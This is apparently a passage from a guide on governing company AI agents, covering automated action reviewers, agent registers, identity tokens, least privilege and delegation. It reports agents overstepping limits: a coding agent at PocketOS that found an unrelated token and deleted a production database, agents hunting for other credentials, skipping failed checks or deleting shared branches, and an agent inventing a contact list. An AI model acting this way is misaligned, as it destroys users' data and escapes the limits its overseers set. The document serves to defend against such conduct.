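The statements helped the agents even more than they helped the reviewers. With the original requests, 91 of 384 tasks ended with changes the user had not authorised. When the agents did the tasks again with the statements included, none of them attempted such a change.

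Yang and colleagues took the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so every one was complete and correct. The experiment therefore shows what good rules can do, but it did not test how easily a company can write them. In a real company, someone has to know that the second invoicing job serves customers on annual plans before anyone can write a rule to protect it.

The wording of the rules also matters. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 28 rules on 2,643 invented tool calls. Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover improved violation detection by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points in all 23 models that could be compared, and reduced false alarms in 21 of them. Beno works for a company in this business, but the finding fits the results of Yang and colleagues.

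Model-based review therefore moves much of the responsibility from the person who approved each action to the person who writes the policy. An engineer who handled a ticket decided on one change and could ask a question first, whereas a policy writer decides in advance about thousands of actions and will never look at most of them. If a rule is missing, the reviewing model can repeat the same mistake all day, and no individual approval will show the cause.

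The deploying company writes only part of this policy. Auto mode initially trusts only the project folder and the places where the project already stores its code, and Anthropic leaves the company to add any other systems. OpenAI lets companies replace one section of its reviewer's instructions. The supplier decides most of the rest, including how to weigh a broken rule against a small risk. In one run with the added statements, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. For nearly all of those 16, the reasons it gave included that the action was small, limited or reversible. The company's rule was clear and the reviewer had applied it correctly, but the supplier's part of the policy allowed the actions.

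Neither developer presents its reviewer as a guarantee. OpenAI describes Auto-review as an addition to a well-designed sandbox and monitoring. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. A company can enforce this advice with an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code ask a person for approval even in auto mode.

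## Keeping a register of agents and tracing their actions

A company can write rules only for the agents it knows it has. An agent register lists these agents, with the owner, purpose, permissions and supplier of each. A log records what an agent did. People call both "visibility", which hides some important gaps.

### Existence, reach and actions

A company may know that an agent exists, what it can access, or what it did without knowing the other two.

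Suppose the finance director approved the billing agent, but nobody checked what its cloud key permits. The company knows the agent exists but not that it could delete every invoicing job. Similarly, in the AWS disruption of December 2025, engineers knew they were using Kiro, but its permissions were wider than intended.

A security team can have an accurate list of what every account can do and still not know that a developer has connected an agent to one of them. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which a team in a hurry makes this mistake, giving a purchasing agent an existing service account (one meant for software rather than a person). Two weeks later, auditors find orders that nobody had the authority to place, and the agent has also changed suppliers' bank details.

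A company can also have a record of an action without knowing about the agent. The cloud provider's log may show that someone used the clerk's key to switch off an invoicing job at 14:02. The entry is correct, but it doesn't show that an agent used the key or what else the agent could have done with it.

### A sample register entry

An entry for the billing agent might look like this. The name and dates are fictional.

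| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Maria Lindqvist, head of billing operations |
| Purpose | Find the cause of billing complaints and propose corrections |
| Model and supplier | Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, in a harness the company built |
| Credentials | One key each for the database, the cloud account and email, which no other agent or person uses |
| Systems reached | Customer database (read only), invoicing jobs at the cloud provider (read and change), outgoing email |
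| Actions allowed without a person | Read customer records and job lists, draft emails |
| Actions that need a person | Change a job (a billing engineer approves), send a refund request (the clerk approves) |
| Log location | The company's central log store, where the agent cannot edit or delete entries |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model or the tools change |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, when the keys stop working unless the owner renews them |

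The register should list a person as each agent's owner, because an investigator can't tell from a team name whom to call. When that person leaves the company, someone else has to take over their agents, just as someone takes over their staff.

The register entry does not by itself limit what the agent can do. If the cloud key still lets the agent change jobs without approval, the agent can do so regardless of the entry. Software can compare the "systems reached" line with the actual permissions every night and report any difference, which is more reliable than asking owners to keep the line up to date.

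The expiry date is the only field that still has an effect if everyone forgets about the agent, provided the agent's keys stop working on that date. But an agent that customers depend on could then stop in the middle of a job, so its owner needs a warning well beforehand.

### Finding agents that nobody registered

Some teams don't register their agents because approval takes too long, so a register that takes a month to get into will miss the agents that people build fastest. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, describes interviews that AWS conducted with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations still used review processes designed for six-month projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it.

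A company can look for the missing agents in records it already keeps.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access grants | Outside services that employees have connected to company email, files or databases, and keys issued to software | Agents that use an employee's own login |
| Network traffic | Computers that regularly contact a model developer's servers, especially at night or hundreds of times an hour | Agents on personal devices or a supplier's computers, and models that run on a laptop |
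| Spending records | Subscriptions, model usage bills and expense claims | Free tools, tools that employees pay for themselves, and features included in an existing contract |

Each search also produces false leads. A chatbot and an agent may contact the same servers, so someone has to ask the employee what the software does.

Agents built into purchased software are especially hard to find. If the supplier of an expenses program adds an agent in a routine update, the agent runs on the supplier's computers, uses access the company granted years ago, and may not appear on any new bill. Reid and colleagues observe that suppliers now add agents to everyday office software, which puts them in the hands of non-technical staff by default. The practical remedy is to ask suppliers about agents in their software and to require notice of new ones in the contract.

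Agents that employees run on their own computers also make a central register hard to maintain, and they often leave keys in local files, according to *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency. Employees may also know that they are breaking the rules. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company, quoted in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), uploads business information to a private AI app despite understanding the risks, and thinks that "blocking access doesn't work". The app may be only a chatbot, but employees could hide an agent just as easily.

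Registered agents can also create unregistered ones by starting sub-agents to do part of a job. If someone shuts down the parent agent and the harness doesn't pass on the signal, the sub-agents keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend time limits so that an abandoned sub-agent eventually stops by itself.

### How complete are registers?

Companies rarely know how many agents they have missed, and none of the recent surveys below measured this. A company can roughly estimate the number by comparing the results of two searches, as biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by comparing two catches.

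Suppose the register lists 80 agents, a search of access grants finds 60, and 40 appear in both. The search found half of the registered agents. If it also found half of the unregistered ones, then the 60 agents it found are half the total:

total ≈ 80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120

The two lists together contain 100 different agents (80 + 60 − 40). The estimated total is 120 (80 × 60 ÷ 40), so about 20 agents are on neither list. The true number missing from both is probably higher. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other, but an agent that runs under an employee's own login is likely to be missing from both.

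Surveys offer only indirect evidence. Pogorelec reports on a survey about AI by the research firm Vanson Bourne, which questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Of these, 87% said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control its use. Few managers would disagree with that, whatever the state of their controls.

Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of "visibility, control or agent permissions". That answer combines three problems, so it doesn't show how many companies had lost track of an agent, and it leaves out those that had done so without noticing. In the same survey, 31% reported unapproved tools in use and 37% said AI had caused confusion about who owns a decision. All these figures reflect managers' beliefs about their own companies. Pogorelec's article paraphrases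 most of the questions and doesn't state who paid for the survey, but it quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI.

AWS also commissioned Strand Partners to survey European businesses, and 24% of those surveyed had a documented approach to responsible AI use. A company without one probably has no agent register either, although the survey was about AI in general. AWS sells services for building and running agents, so it benefits if companies decide they need better tools for this.

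*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) gives the most alarming figure and reports that the agents affected these firms' business or customers. The figure is also the hardest to use, because "gone rogue" could describe anything from a deleted database to a badly worded email. TechRadar tagged the story with the name of Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. A firm also can't accurately report whether an agent has gone rogue unless it can tell its agents' actions from its employees', and many firms have set up their accounts in ways that make this difficult.

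### Why an agent needs its own identity

If the billing agent signs in with the clerk's account, the database, the cloud provider and the email server all record its actions as the clerk's. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't credibly deny it. The clerk could get the blame for the agent's mistake, and a dishonest clerk could blame the agent for something the clerk did. The agent can also open everything the clerk can, including files unrelated to billing.

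A shared service account causes a similar problem. An essay published by O'Reilly compares it to a whole department using one badge to enter the building. The badge also makes it hard to stop a single agent, because cancelling a key that 12 other agents use will stop them as well. (The essay's author works for Redpanda, which sells software for managing agents, and says so.)

NIST therefore wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. The link matters because one agent may work for many people. If the billing agent helps five clerks, a log entry with only the agent's name doesn't show which clerk set the task. Each entry needs to name both the agent and the user or system it acted for, and some tokens can carry both identities.

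The identifier also has to distinguish between copies. A company can start a hundred copies of the billing agent in a minute, each with different instructions and a different history. If they all sign in as "billing agent", an investigator can't tell which one made a change. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for every running copy.

They consider this a solved technical problem within a single company, because established standards already cover it. NIST largely agrees, but notes that companies and software makers haven't settled on a preferred way to run agents. It finds the problem harder when consumers send their own agents to a business, because the business may not be able to tell those agents from people.

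Official guidance is still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which requested comments on a demonstration project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Among other questions, NIST asked whether the details attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. In a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) said that the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses and that the project was still at the planning stage. NIST's latest post on the subject is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), from late October.

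The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government also doesn't yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Tracing a refund through three agents

Suppose a company uses three agents to handle refunds, and a customer complains that the company charged the $40 October fee twice, on 30 September and 1 October. The customer should get $40 back but receives $480.

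| Agent | What it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | The customer's email, with both dates and the amount | Told the billing agent that the customer was charged twice in October and should get the later charge back |
| Billing agent | The support agent's message | Found two charges dated October ($40 on the 1st, and $480 for an annual add-on on the 3rd) and requested a refund of the later one |
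| Payments agent | A request to refund the charge of 3 October | Refunded $480 |

If the three agents write to one log, and every entry has the same case number, an investigator can work backwards in a few minutes. The refund matches the billing agent's request, and the request matches the support agent's message. But the message doesn't match the customer's email, because the support agent left out the dates and the amount.

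Now suppose each agent keeps its own log, which lists its actions but not the messages it received. The payments log shows a refund that the billing agent requested. The billing log shows a search for October charges and a choice between two of them. The support log shows that the agent read an email and passed on a complaint. Only the billing agent's choice looks wrong, so the company will probably blame the billing agent and change its instructions, and the support agent will continue to leave out dates.

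Separate logs can also cause more ordinary problems. If the support team deletes its log after 30 days and an accountant notices the refund at the end of the quarter, the only evidence of what caused it is gone.

Reid and colleagues call the failure to find which agent caused an outcome "causal attribution failure" and describe three ways it can happen. First, the record may be incomplete, as with the separate logs. Second, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record. With the shared log, people could still argue about whether the main fault was the support agent's omission or the billing agent's failure to notice that $40 and $480 can't be the same charge billed twice. Third, there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

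Better records help with the first two problems, but not when no single agent is at fault. Reid and colleagues say a company can then only attribute the outcome to the agents as a group. They suggest deciding in advance which people answer for the system, so that the company doesn't depend on finding one faulty agent afterwards.

A company can identify an agent but fail to find the person who authorised it. Reid and colleagues treat this as a separate failure and trace it to gaps in identity management, such as shared accounts, agents that serve several people without recording which one they are working for, or identifiers that aren't linked to an owner.

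In mid-2025, an error spread between agents in a public experiment called AI Village. Several agents were organising an event together when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name in a shared folder. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

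A log of the messages between these agents would have shown only part of how the error spread, because it also spread through the file. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared files with who created them and on what evidence. Which agent was at fault is also debatable, since o3 invented the list but Claude Sonnet's file made it look real.

The way agents hand work to each other affects how easily it can be traced. If the support agent had been required to fill in a form with fields for the date and amount of each charge, a blank field would have shown what was missing, perhaps before the refund went out. Reid and colleagues recommend such forms over free text. They also cite a study by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only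 a small fraction of earlier errors. An investigator should therefore check the earlier agents as well as the one that took the final action.

The O'Reilly essay argues for recording all of an agent's inputs and outputs, along with the versions of the model, instructions and tools, because nobody can inspect a language model's code to find the line that caused a bad decision. Software that the agent can't influence should keep the record, since a confused or compromised agent can produce a convincing but false account of its own work.

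Complete records contain customers' emails, addresses and payment details, so they need their own access rules and deletion dates, and someone has to read them when something goes wrong. This work is a bigger burden than storage, which the essay plausibly describes as cheap compared with running the model.

### How far agents resemble employees

Many of these measures come from managing people. An employee has a defined role, a manager, a personal login and a regular review, and an agent can have all of these. Reid and colleagues think companies can extend several existing practices to agents, including limited permissions, separation of duties and audit trails. The executives AWS interviewed have also had to decide how much freedom to give a new agent. AWS advises companies to treat this "like probation for a new hire", requiring human approval at first and relaxing that requirement as the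 agent proves reliable.

Comparing agents with employees is useful mainly because it shows which steps are missing for agents. "We hire people over weeks or months. We hire agents in minutes," says Matt Caulfield of Cisco in VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article that Cisco paid for. Nobody can join the payroll without HR knowing, but an agent can start work without anyone registering it. A company can prevent this by refusing to issue credentials to any agent that isn't in the register, although employees could still lend agents their own logins.

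Probation is less useful for agents than for employees. An employee who did good work in March will probably do similar work in April, but an agent may be running on a new model by then. Its record under the old model is weak evidence of how it will behave under the new one, so the company should review the agent again whenever its model, instructions or tools change.

Agents also differ from employees in that they can be copied. If one employee misunderstands the refund policy, colleagues may still apply it correctly, but a hundred copies of an agent with the same faulty instruction can all make the same mistake at once. The mistake is also quicker to fix, because correcting the shared instruction corrects every copy. A manager can learn little about a whole department by reviewing one employee's work, but a review of one agent may reveal a fault in all its copies.

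Many agents finish their work in minutes, so it makes no sense to review each copy of an agent annually. The owner should review the design that the copies share, and the log should record a separate identifier for each copy. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes short-lived identities unique to each agent, because most identity systems are designed for accounts that people keep for years.

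Employees have reason to be careful, and to tell the truth when questioned, because they could lose their jobs or face legal action. Neither threat works on an agent, so its explanation of why it refunded $480 can't replace a good record. Deterrence can still work on the person named as the agent's owner, but only if that person has the time and authority to change what the agent does.

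## Permissions and delegated authority

An agent's owner controls it largely through permissions, but people use that word for three things that can differ. The first is the agent's technical ability to act, which depends on the credentials it can obtain. The second is its authorization, which depends on the company's rules and the instructions for the task. The third is its principal's intent, meaning the answer that person would have given if the agent had described the action and asked.

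The billing agent's technical access, its formal permission and the clerk's intent all differ. Its cloud key lets it change every invoicing job, and the cloud provider's system checks only that key. Its register entry permits it to change a job only after a billing engineer approves. The clerk wanted the customer to get the money back and had no opinion about invoicing jobs.

### The PocketOS deletion

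PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, wrote about 30 hours later.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

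To do this, the agent looked for an API token, a key that software uses to send requests to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and says he did not know it could also delete data. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the volume had the same name in staging and in production. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the production volume, in nine seconds by Crane's account, without asking for confirmation.

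The volume's backups were lost with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his account, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

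Railway could recover the data because it kept separate disaster backups offsite. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour, but that a three-month gap remained. Railway's account, by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all its data back. Railway has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is probably right, because the gap in the article matches the one Crane described before the recovery.

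Railway began delaying API deletions by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made in its dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason. The company also said it would make clearer how much access each token gives. The Deep Dive found no public statement from Anthropic or Cursor at the time.

Crane blames Railway and Cursor more than the model. He had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions. He concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice and that the systems receiving the requests have to enforce limits. The incident supports him, because the model could fail to follow a written rule against deletion, but a token without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the request whatever the model generated.

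Much of the attention went to what Crane calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The list suggests that the rules were in the prompt, but like any agent's account of its own work, it is poor evidence of why the agent ignored them.

### Every key within reach

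An inventory of the keys PocketOS had given its agent would have missed the one that mattered. An agent's real power is the sum of what every credential it can reach allows:

power = P(k₁) ∪ P(k₂) ∪ … ∪ P(kₙ)

Here k₁ to kₙ are all the credentials the agent can read, including any it finds by accident. P(k) is the set of actions that credential k allows, and ∪ combines the sets. If one of those credentials opens a password store, the credentials in that store are included too.

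Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, a billing agent needs to read customer records and send email. With both permissions, it can email those records to anyone, although neither permission alone would allow this.

Incidents like the one at PocketOS have happened elsewhere. In one entry in Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour, an agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, exposing it to any other user or program that could read files there.

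In both Crane's account and the first entry in Anthropic's log, the agent began looking for other credentials when one didn't work. This makes it risky to give an agent a limited key and run it on a computer that also holds keys that allow more access. The company has to search the agent's environment for keys as the agent might, then remove them or run the agent in a sandbox where it cannot read them.

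### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. The token the agent found violated this principle in every respect. The right-hand column shows what the token's intended job would have required.

| | The token the agent found | A token for managing domains |
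|---|---|---|
| Operations | Everything, including deleting storage | Add and remove domains |
| What it covers | The whole account | One service |
| Lifetime | Long-lived | Fifteen minutes, say |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Crane could have used a narrower token. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab says a token can cover an account, a workspace or a single project, and that customers can also limit a project token to one environment. But Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind.

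Abdelwahab's list answers only part of Crane's complaint. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But the three kinds of token differ in how much of the account they cover, and the list mentions no way to limit one to domain changes. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live service, a token for production might have been able to delete the production volume too. (Railway has a fourth option with finer permissions, but designed it for outside apps that act for a user.)

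Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from forgotten keys. Suppose a company issues ten keys a week and never cancels any. After a year, 520 working keys remain in files, chat messages and old laptops. If each key instead expires after 15 minutes, a week's ten keys together work for 150 of the week's 10,080 minutes, so an old key that an agent finds will almost always have expired.

Nobody can create keys by hand every 15 minutes, so software has to issue them. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security firm's blog post, describes the usual method. An agent proves that it is running on the company's own infrastructure and receives a short-lived token, so the company doesn't have to store a permanent key in a file.

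Giving a key a short lifetime doesn't prevent misuse before it expires. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, a hundredth of a fifteen-minute lifetime, so limiting which operations a key allows and what it covers matters at least as much as limiting how long it lasts.

### Do tight permissions backfire?

Some people object that least privilege makes agents useless. Agents are useful mainly because they can work out how to do a task themselves, and nobody can list in advance every permission they will need. If an agent stops each time it lacks a permission, staff will lose patience and grant it everything. The agent then has broader permissions than the company's written policy allows.

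There is good evidence that people give agents broad permissions because narrower ones take more work to set up. Anthropic says many Claude Code users set up blanket permissions for convenience, which is consistent with the broad settings UpGuard found in public projects. Anthropic also describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. At PocketOS, the broad token was the easiest one to create.

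These examples show that people choose broad permissions when narrow ones take more work. That is partly a fault in the products, and suppliers can fix it. When a customer connects an agent through Railway's newer interface, for instance, Railway asks which projects the agent may reach and issues short-lived tokens that never have to be saved in a file. Choosing one project takes no more effort than choosing all of them. (Abdelwahab adds that the interface's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, which goes too far, since an agent can misuse a permitted tool.)

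A company can also grant broad permissions where mistakes would do little harm. An agent with full access to a disposable copy of the database, and no access to the real one, will seldom have to stop and ask for approval. The PocketOS agent could have had full access to staging without putting any reservations at risk. If an agent needs a permission only occasionally, a person can grant it for one task and then let it expire.

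The objection still holds for agents whose ordinary work is risky. An agent that repairs live systems during outages needs broad permissions on those systems, possibly in the middle of the night. The company must either grant those permissions and rely more on other safeguards, or withhold them and accept that the agent will only diagnose the problem and leave the repair to an engineer.

### Tokens that name two parties

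Least privilege limits how much authority an agent has, but a system also needs a way to identify whose authority the agent is using. Companies can record this with an on-behalf-of token, which names both the agent and the principal it acts for. These tokens build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app part of their access, such as permission to see their calendar, without sharing a password. The relevant extension, OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693), was published in January 2020, before today's agents.

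Suppose the clerk asks the billing agent to look up an invoice. The harness sends the company's login service two tokens, one that identifies the clerk and one that identifies the agent, and asks for a third to use with the customer database. If the login service's rules allow this agent to act for this clerk, it issues a token like this one, with invented values:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
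| iss | Company login service | Who issued the token |
| sub | clerk-0417 | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| act | billing-agent, copy 88 | The agent making the request |
| aud | Customer database | The only system that should accept the token |
| scope | Read invoices | What the token allows |
| exp | 14:17 | When it stops working, 15 minutes after issue |

The database can now log both names, so its record no longer attributes the agent's actions to the clerk alone.

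The token can also prevent actions, if the login service grants only what both parties are allowed to do:

authority = what the clerk may do ∩ what the agent may do

RFC 8693 lets the company decide whether to limit a token to the overlap between the two sets of permissions, so including both names in the token does not guarantee that limit. In the billing case, the clerk had no right to change invoicing jobs. If the token had been limited to the overlap, the cloud provider would have refused the change and the question would have gone to an engineer.

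### The confused deputy

A program with more authority than its users can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone leads into misusing its authority. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a folder that contained the company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

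Suppose a company's HR agent has a key to every salary record because it answers questions from all staff. An employee who may see only their own salary asks the agent to compare it with a colleague's. The HR system checks the agent's key, finds it valid and returns both figures, which the agent passes on to the employee. If the agent had instead used an on-behalf-of token limited to records that both it and the employee may see, the HR system would have refused to return the colleague's salary.

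The same token would not help if the agent is acting for someone who is allowed to take the harmful action. Suppose an agent processes invoices for a manager who may change suppliers' bank details. A thief sends an invoice with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent updates the account number. The token correctly names the manager and the agent, and both have permission to make the change, but the instruction came from the thief.

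Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Reading invoices does not require permission to change bank details, so the access token for that task should not include it. To verify a change to bank details, someone can phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

### When an agent delegates to another

When an agent starts a sub-agent, the rule for how much authority to pass on combines two limits:

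sub-agent's authority ⊆ parent's authority ∩ what the task needs

A sub-agent should have only the permissions its task needs, and none that its parent agent lacks. Suppose a billing agent may read all customer records and draft emails, and it starts a sub-agent to list one customer's charges for October. The sub-agent should be able to read that customer's invoices and do nothing else. If the billing agent wants a sub-agent to switch off an invoicing job but may not do so itself, the sub-agent must not get that permission either, and the request has to go to someone who can grant it.

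A sub-agent should have only the permissions that its parent holds and its task requires. If every handoff follows this rule, authority can shrink along a chain of agents but never grow. The limit to the parent's authority prevents an agent from escaping its restrictions by delegating to a more powerful one. If sub-agents were not also limited to what their tasks require, each would inherit all of its parent's powers, and an attacker who misled one through a malicious web page would gain them too. A harness that runs all its sub-agents on the same computer with the same keys enforces only the limit to the parent's authority.

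Existing tokens can record a chain of delegation but do little to enforce it. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier agents in its "act" field, but the receiving system must treat them as information only and base its access decision on the principal and the current agent. The login service therefore has to enforce any rules about the chain each time it issues a token. Darinor describes this as a delegation chain that nobody enforces yet.

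The principal's intent can also get lost along a chain of delegation. In Claude Code, a sub-agent receives its parent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic's automated reviewer therefore checks the task when the parent delegates it, while the reviewer can still compare it with the user's own words. The reviewer checks again when the sub-agent finishes, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. If the second check finds a problem, the parent still receives the results, but with a warning attached.

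### The state of the standards

As of early December 2026, no agreed standard covers all of agent authorisation. Companies can use OAuth and token exchange now, and several groups are working on what they don't cover.

Much of this happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its OAuth group held a series of meetings in September to examine whether some old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. But Flanagan (2026), a consultant who follows identity standards, cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a proposal does not become a standard just because the group discusses it. Her guide to the field, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026), starts with two independent proposals that are both named AAuth.

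| Work | What it deals with | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | Tokens that name a principal and an agent | Published in 2020 |
| AAuth, by Dick Hardt | Authorisation for agents | Contributed to work at the OpenID Foundation |
| AAuth, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White | Authorisation for agents, as an extension of OAuth | Proposal |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Identity for agents | In progress in an IETF working group |
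| Workload Authorization Grant | Agents that act on their own behalf | Individual draft with no formal standing |

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell et al., 2026), a draft with authors from both Anthropic and OpenAI, describes a method in which a service would decide once to trust the platform that hosts a company's agents. An administrator would then no longer have to set up each agent separately. The draft excludes agents that act for a user, but it is intended to work alongside methods that cover them.

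Changes are reaching products faster through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, the July version made six refinements to the protocol's use of OAuth, including how it handles long-running work. In the United States, NIST's demonstration project has not yet produced reference designs. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that NIST treats delegation from one agent to a second and then a third as an open question. It tells companies that depend on such chains to "expect to pioneer".

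Identifying agents is difficult partly because people want different things from an agent's identity. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan observes that knowing which software sent a request does very little to help a service decide whether to allow it. The service could also ask for the purpose of the request, but the answer may reveal private information. An airline that asks why an agent wants a certain flight may learn about the traveller's medical condition, or a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

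Even published standards are only as useful as the products that implement them. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) that studies threats to agent systems told NIST that people and agents expect finer control than existing identity systems provide. Crane, for example, wrongly assumed that a token made for domains could only change domains.

### What an instruction authorises

Even with a perfect access token, what a principal said can differ from what they meant. Anthropic's incident log includes three cases in which the agent was technically able to act and its instructions arguably covered the action. Claude Code's auto mode is designed to block all three actions.

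| The instruction | What the agent did | What the instruction plainly authorises | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern | Deleting some of the user's own old branches | Whether it covers shared copies, and what counts as old |
| "Cancel my job" | Found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Cancelling one job that belongs to the user | Whether this was the job |
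| A request to deploy | Tried again with a setting that skips verification after a check failed | Deploying if the checks pass | Whether the user would, or could, waive the check |

A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Developers keep branches on their own computers and on a server they share with colleagues, so a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't specify which ones to delete. Anthropic would block the deletion because the request is vague, the action is destructive, and the user may have meant only the local copies. But the clutter that annoys a team is often on the server, and an agent that deleted only local branches would irritate someone responsible for tidying the server. The right decision may depend on the user, so people who picture different users will disagree about this case. The agent could resolve the ambiguity in a few seconds by showing the user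 a list of branches before deleting any.

The user who wrote "cancel my job" clearly wanted a job cancelled, meaning a program running on computers that several people share. The agent chose one because its name looked similar. If the user had only one job running, most people would call the choice sensible. If the user had three, or the job with the closest name belonged to a colleague, the instruction gave the agent no authority over the job it picked. Whether the same instruction authorises the same command therefore depends on which jobs are running and who owns them, which the agent could have looked up. The agent should check who owns the job, and ask the user if more than one fits.

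People disagree about the failed deployment for another reason. Deploying means putting a new version of a program into use, and the agent used a setting that skips a failed check. Some people think a practical colleague would have done the same. Many engineers have seen a check fail because the check itself was broken. The setting exists for such cases, and an engineer might well use it during an outage. But a colleague would know why the check had failed and would have to answer for skipping it. The check may also protect other teams that use the same systems. The user may then have no right to waive it, and without that right can't authorize the agent to skip it.

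In auto mode, Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The reviewer should treat "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, and should not extend approval of one action to the next similar one. Auto mode lets the agent read and make most edits within a project without review, because an agent would be unusable if users had to specify every file it should open.

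Blocking an agent from acting on a guess will annoy users whose intent it guessed correctly, even when the action is risky. The block makes sense when a wrong guess would cause far more trouble than a question. Suppose the agent guesses correctly nine times out of ten, a question takes the user one minute, and a wrongly deleted branch takes a colleague three hours to rebuild. Over ten requests, asking would take the user ten minutes, while guessing would take the colleague three hours. If a wrong guess took only five minutes to fix, guessing would take less time than asking. People who disagree about these cases often have different consequences in mind, and a company can settle many of the disputes in advance by deciding which actions always require a question and who is authorized to answer it.

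## Acting on systems that belong to others

A company can set its agent's permissions correctly and still be unable to investigate or fix problems alone, because the agent acts on computers that belong to someone else. The billing agent, for example, changes computing jobs at a cloud provider and emails a payment processor. If either action goes wrong, the company needs the provider's or the processor's help.

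### Five powers of control

Control over a system consists of five powers, and different organisations can hold them:

1. Seeing activity means learning what an agent does on the system soon enough to respond.
2. Setting permissions means deciding which actions the system accepts from the agent.
3. Keeping logs means holding a record that nobody else can change or delete.
4. Reversing an action means restoring the earlier state without needing anyone else's consent.
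5. Stopping an agent means preventing it from taking further actions on the system.

PocketOS, for example, held a key that could delete its production data, but only its hosting company could restore it. The table shows what control a company usually keeps in four places, though a contract can give it more in some cases.

| Power | Its own servers | A cloud provider | A partner's platform | The open web |
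|---|---|---|---|---|
| See activity | Yes, if it monitors them | What the provider's tools report | What the partner chooses to show | Only its own agent's requests and the replies |
| Set permissions | Yes | Yes, within the options on offer | It can narrow its agent's access, but the partner sets the maximum | It can only restrict its own agent |
| Keep logs | Yes | Copies of the provider's logs for its account | Its own side of each exchange | Its own side of each exchange |
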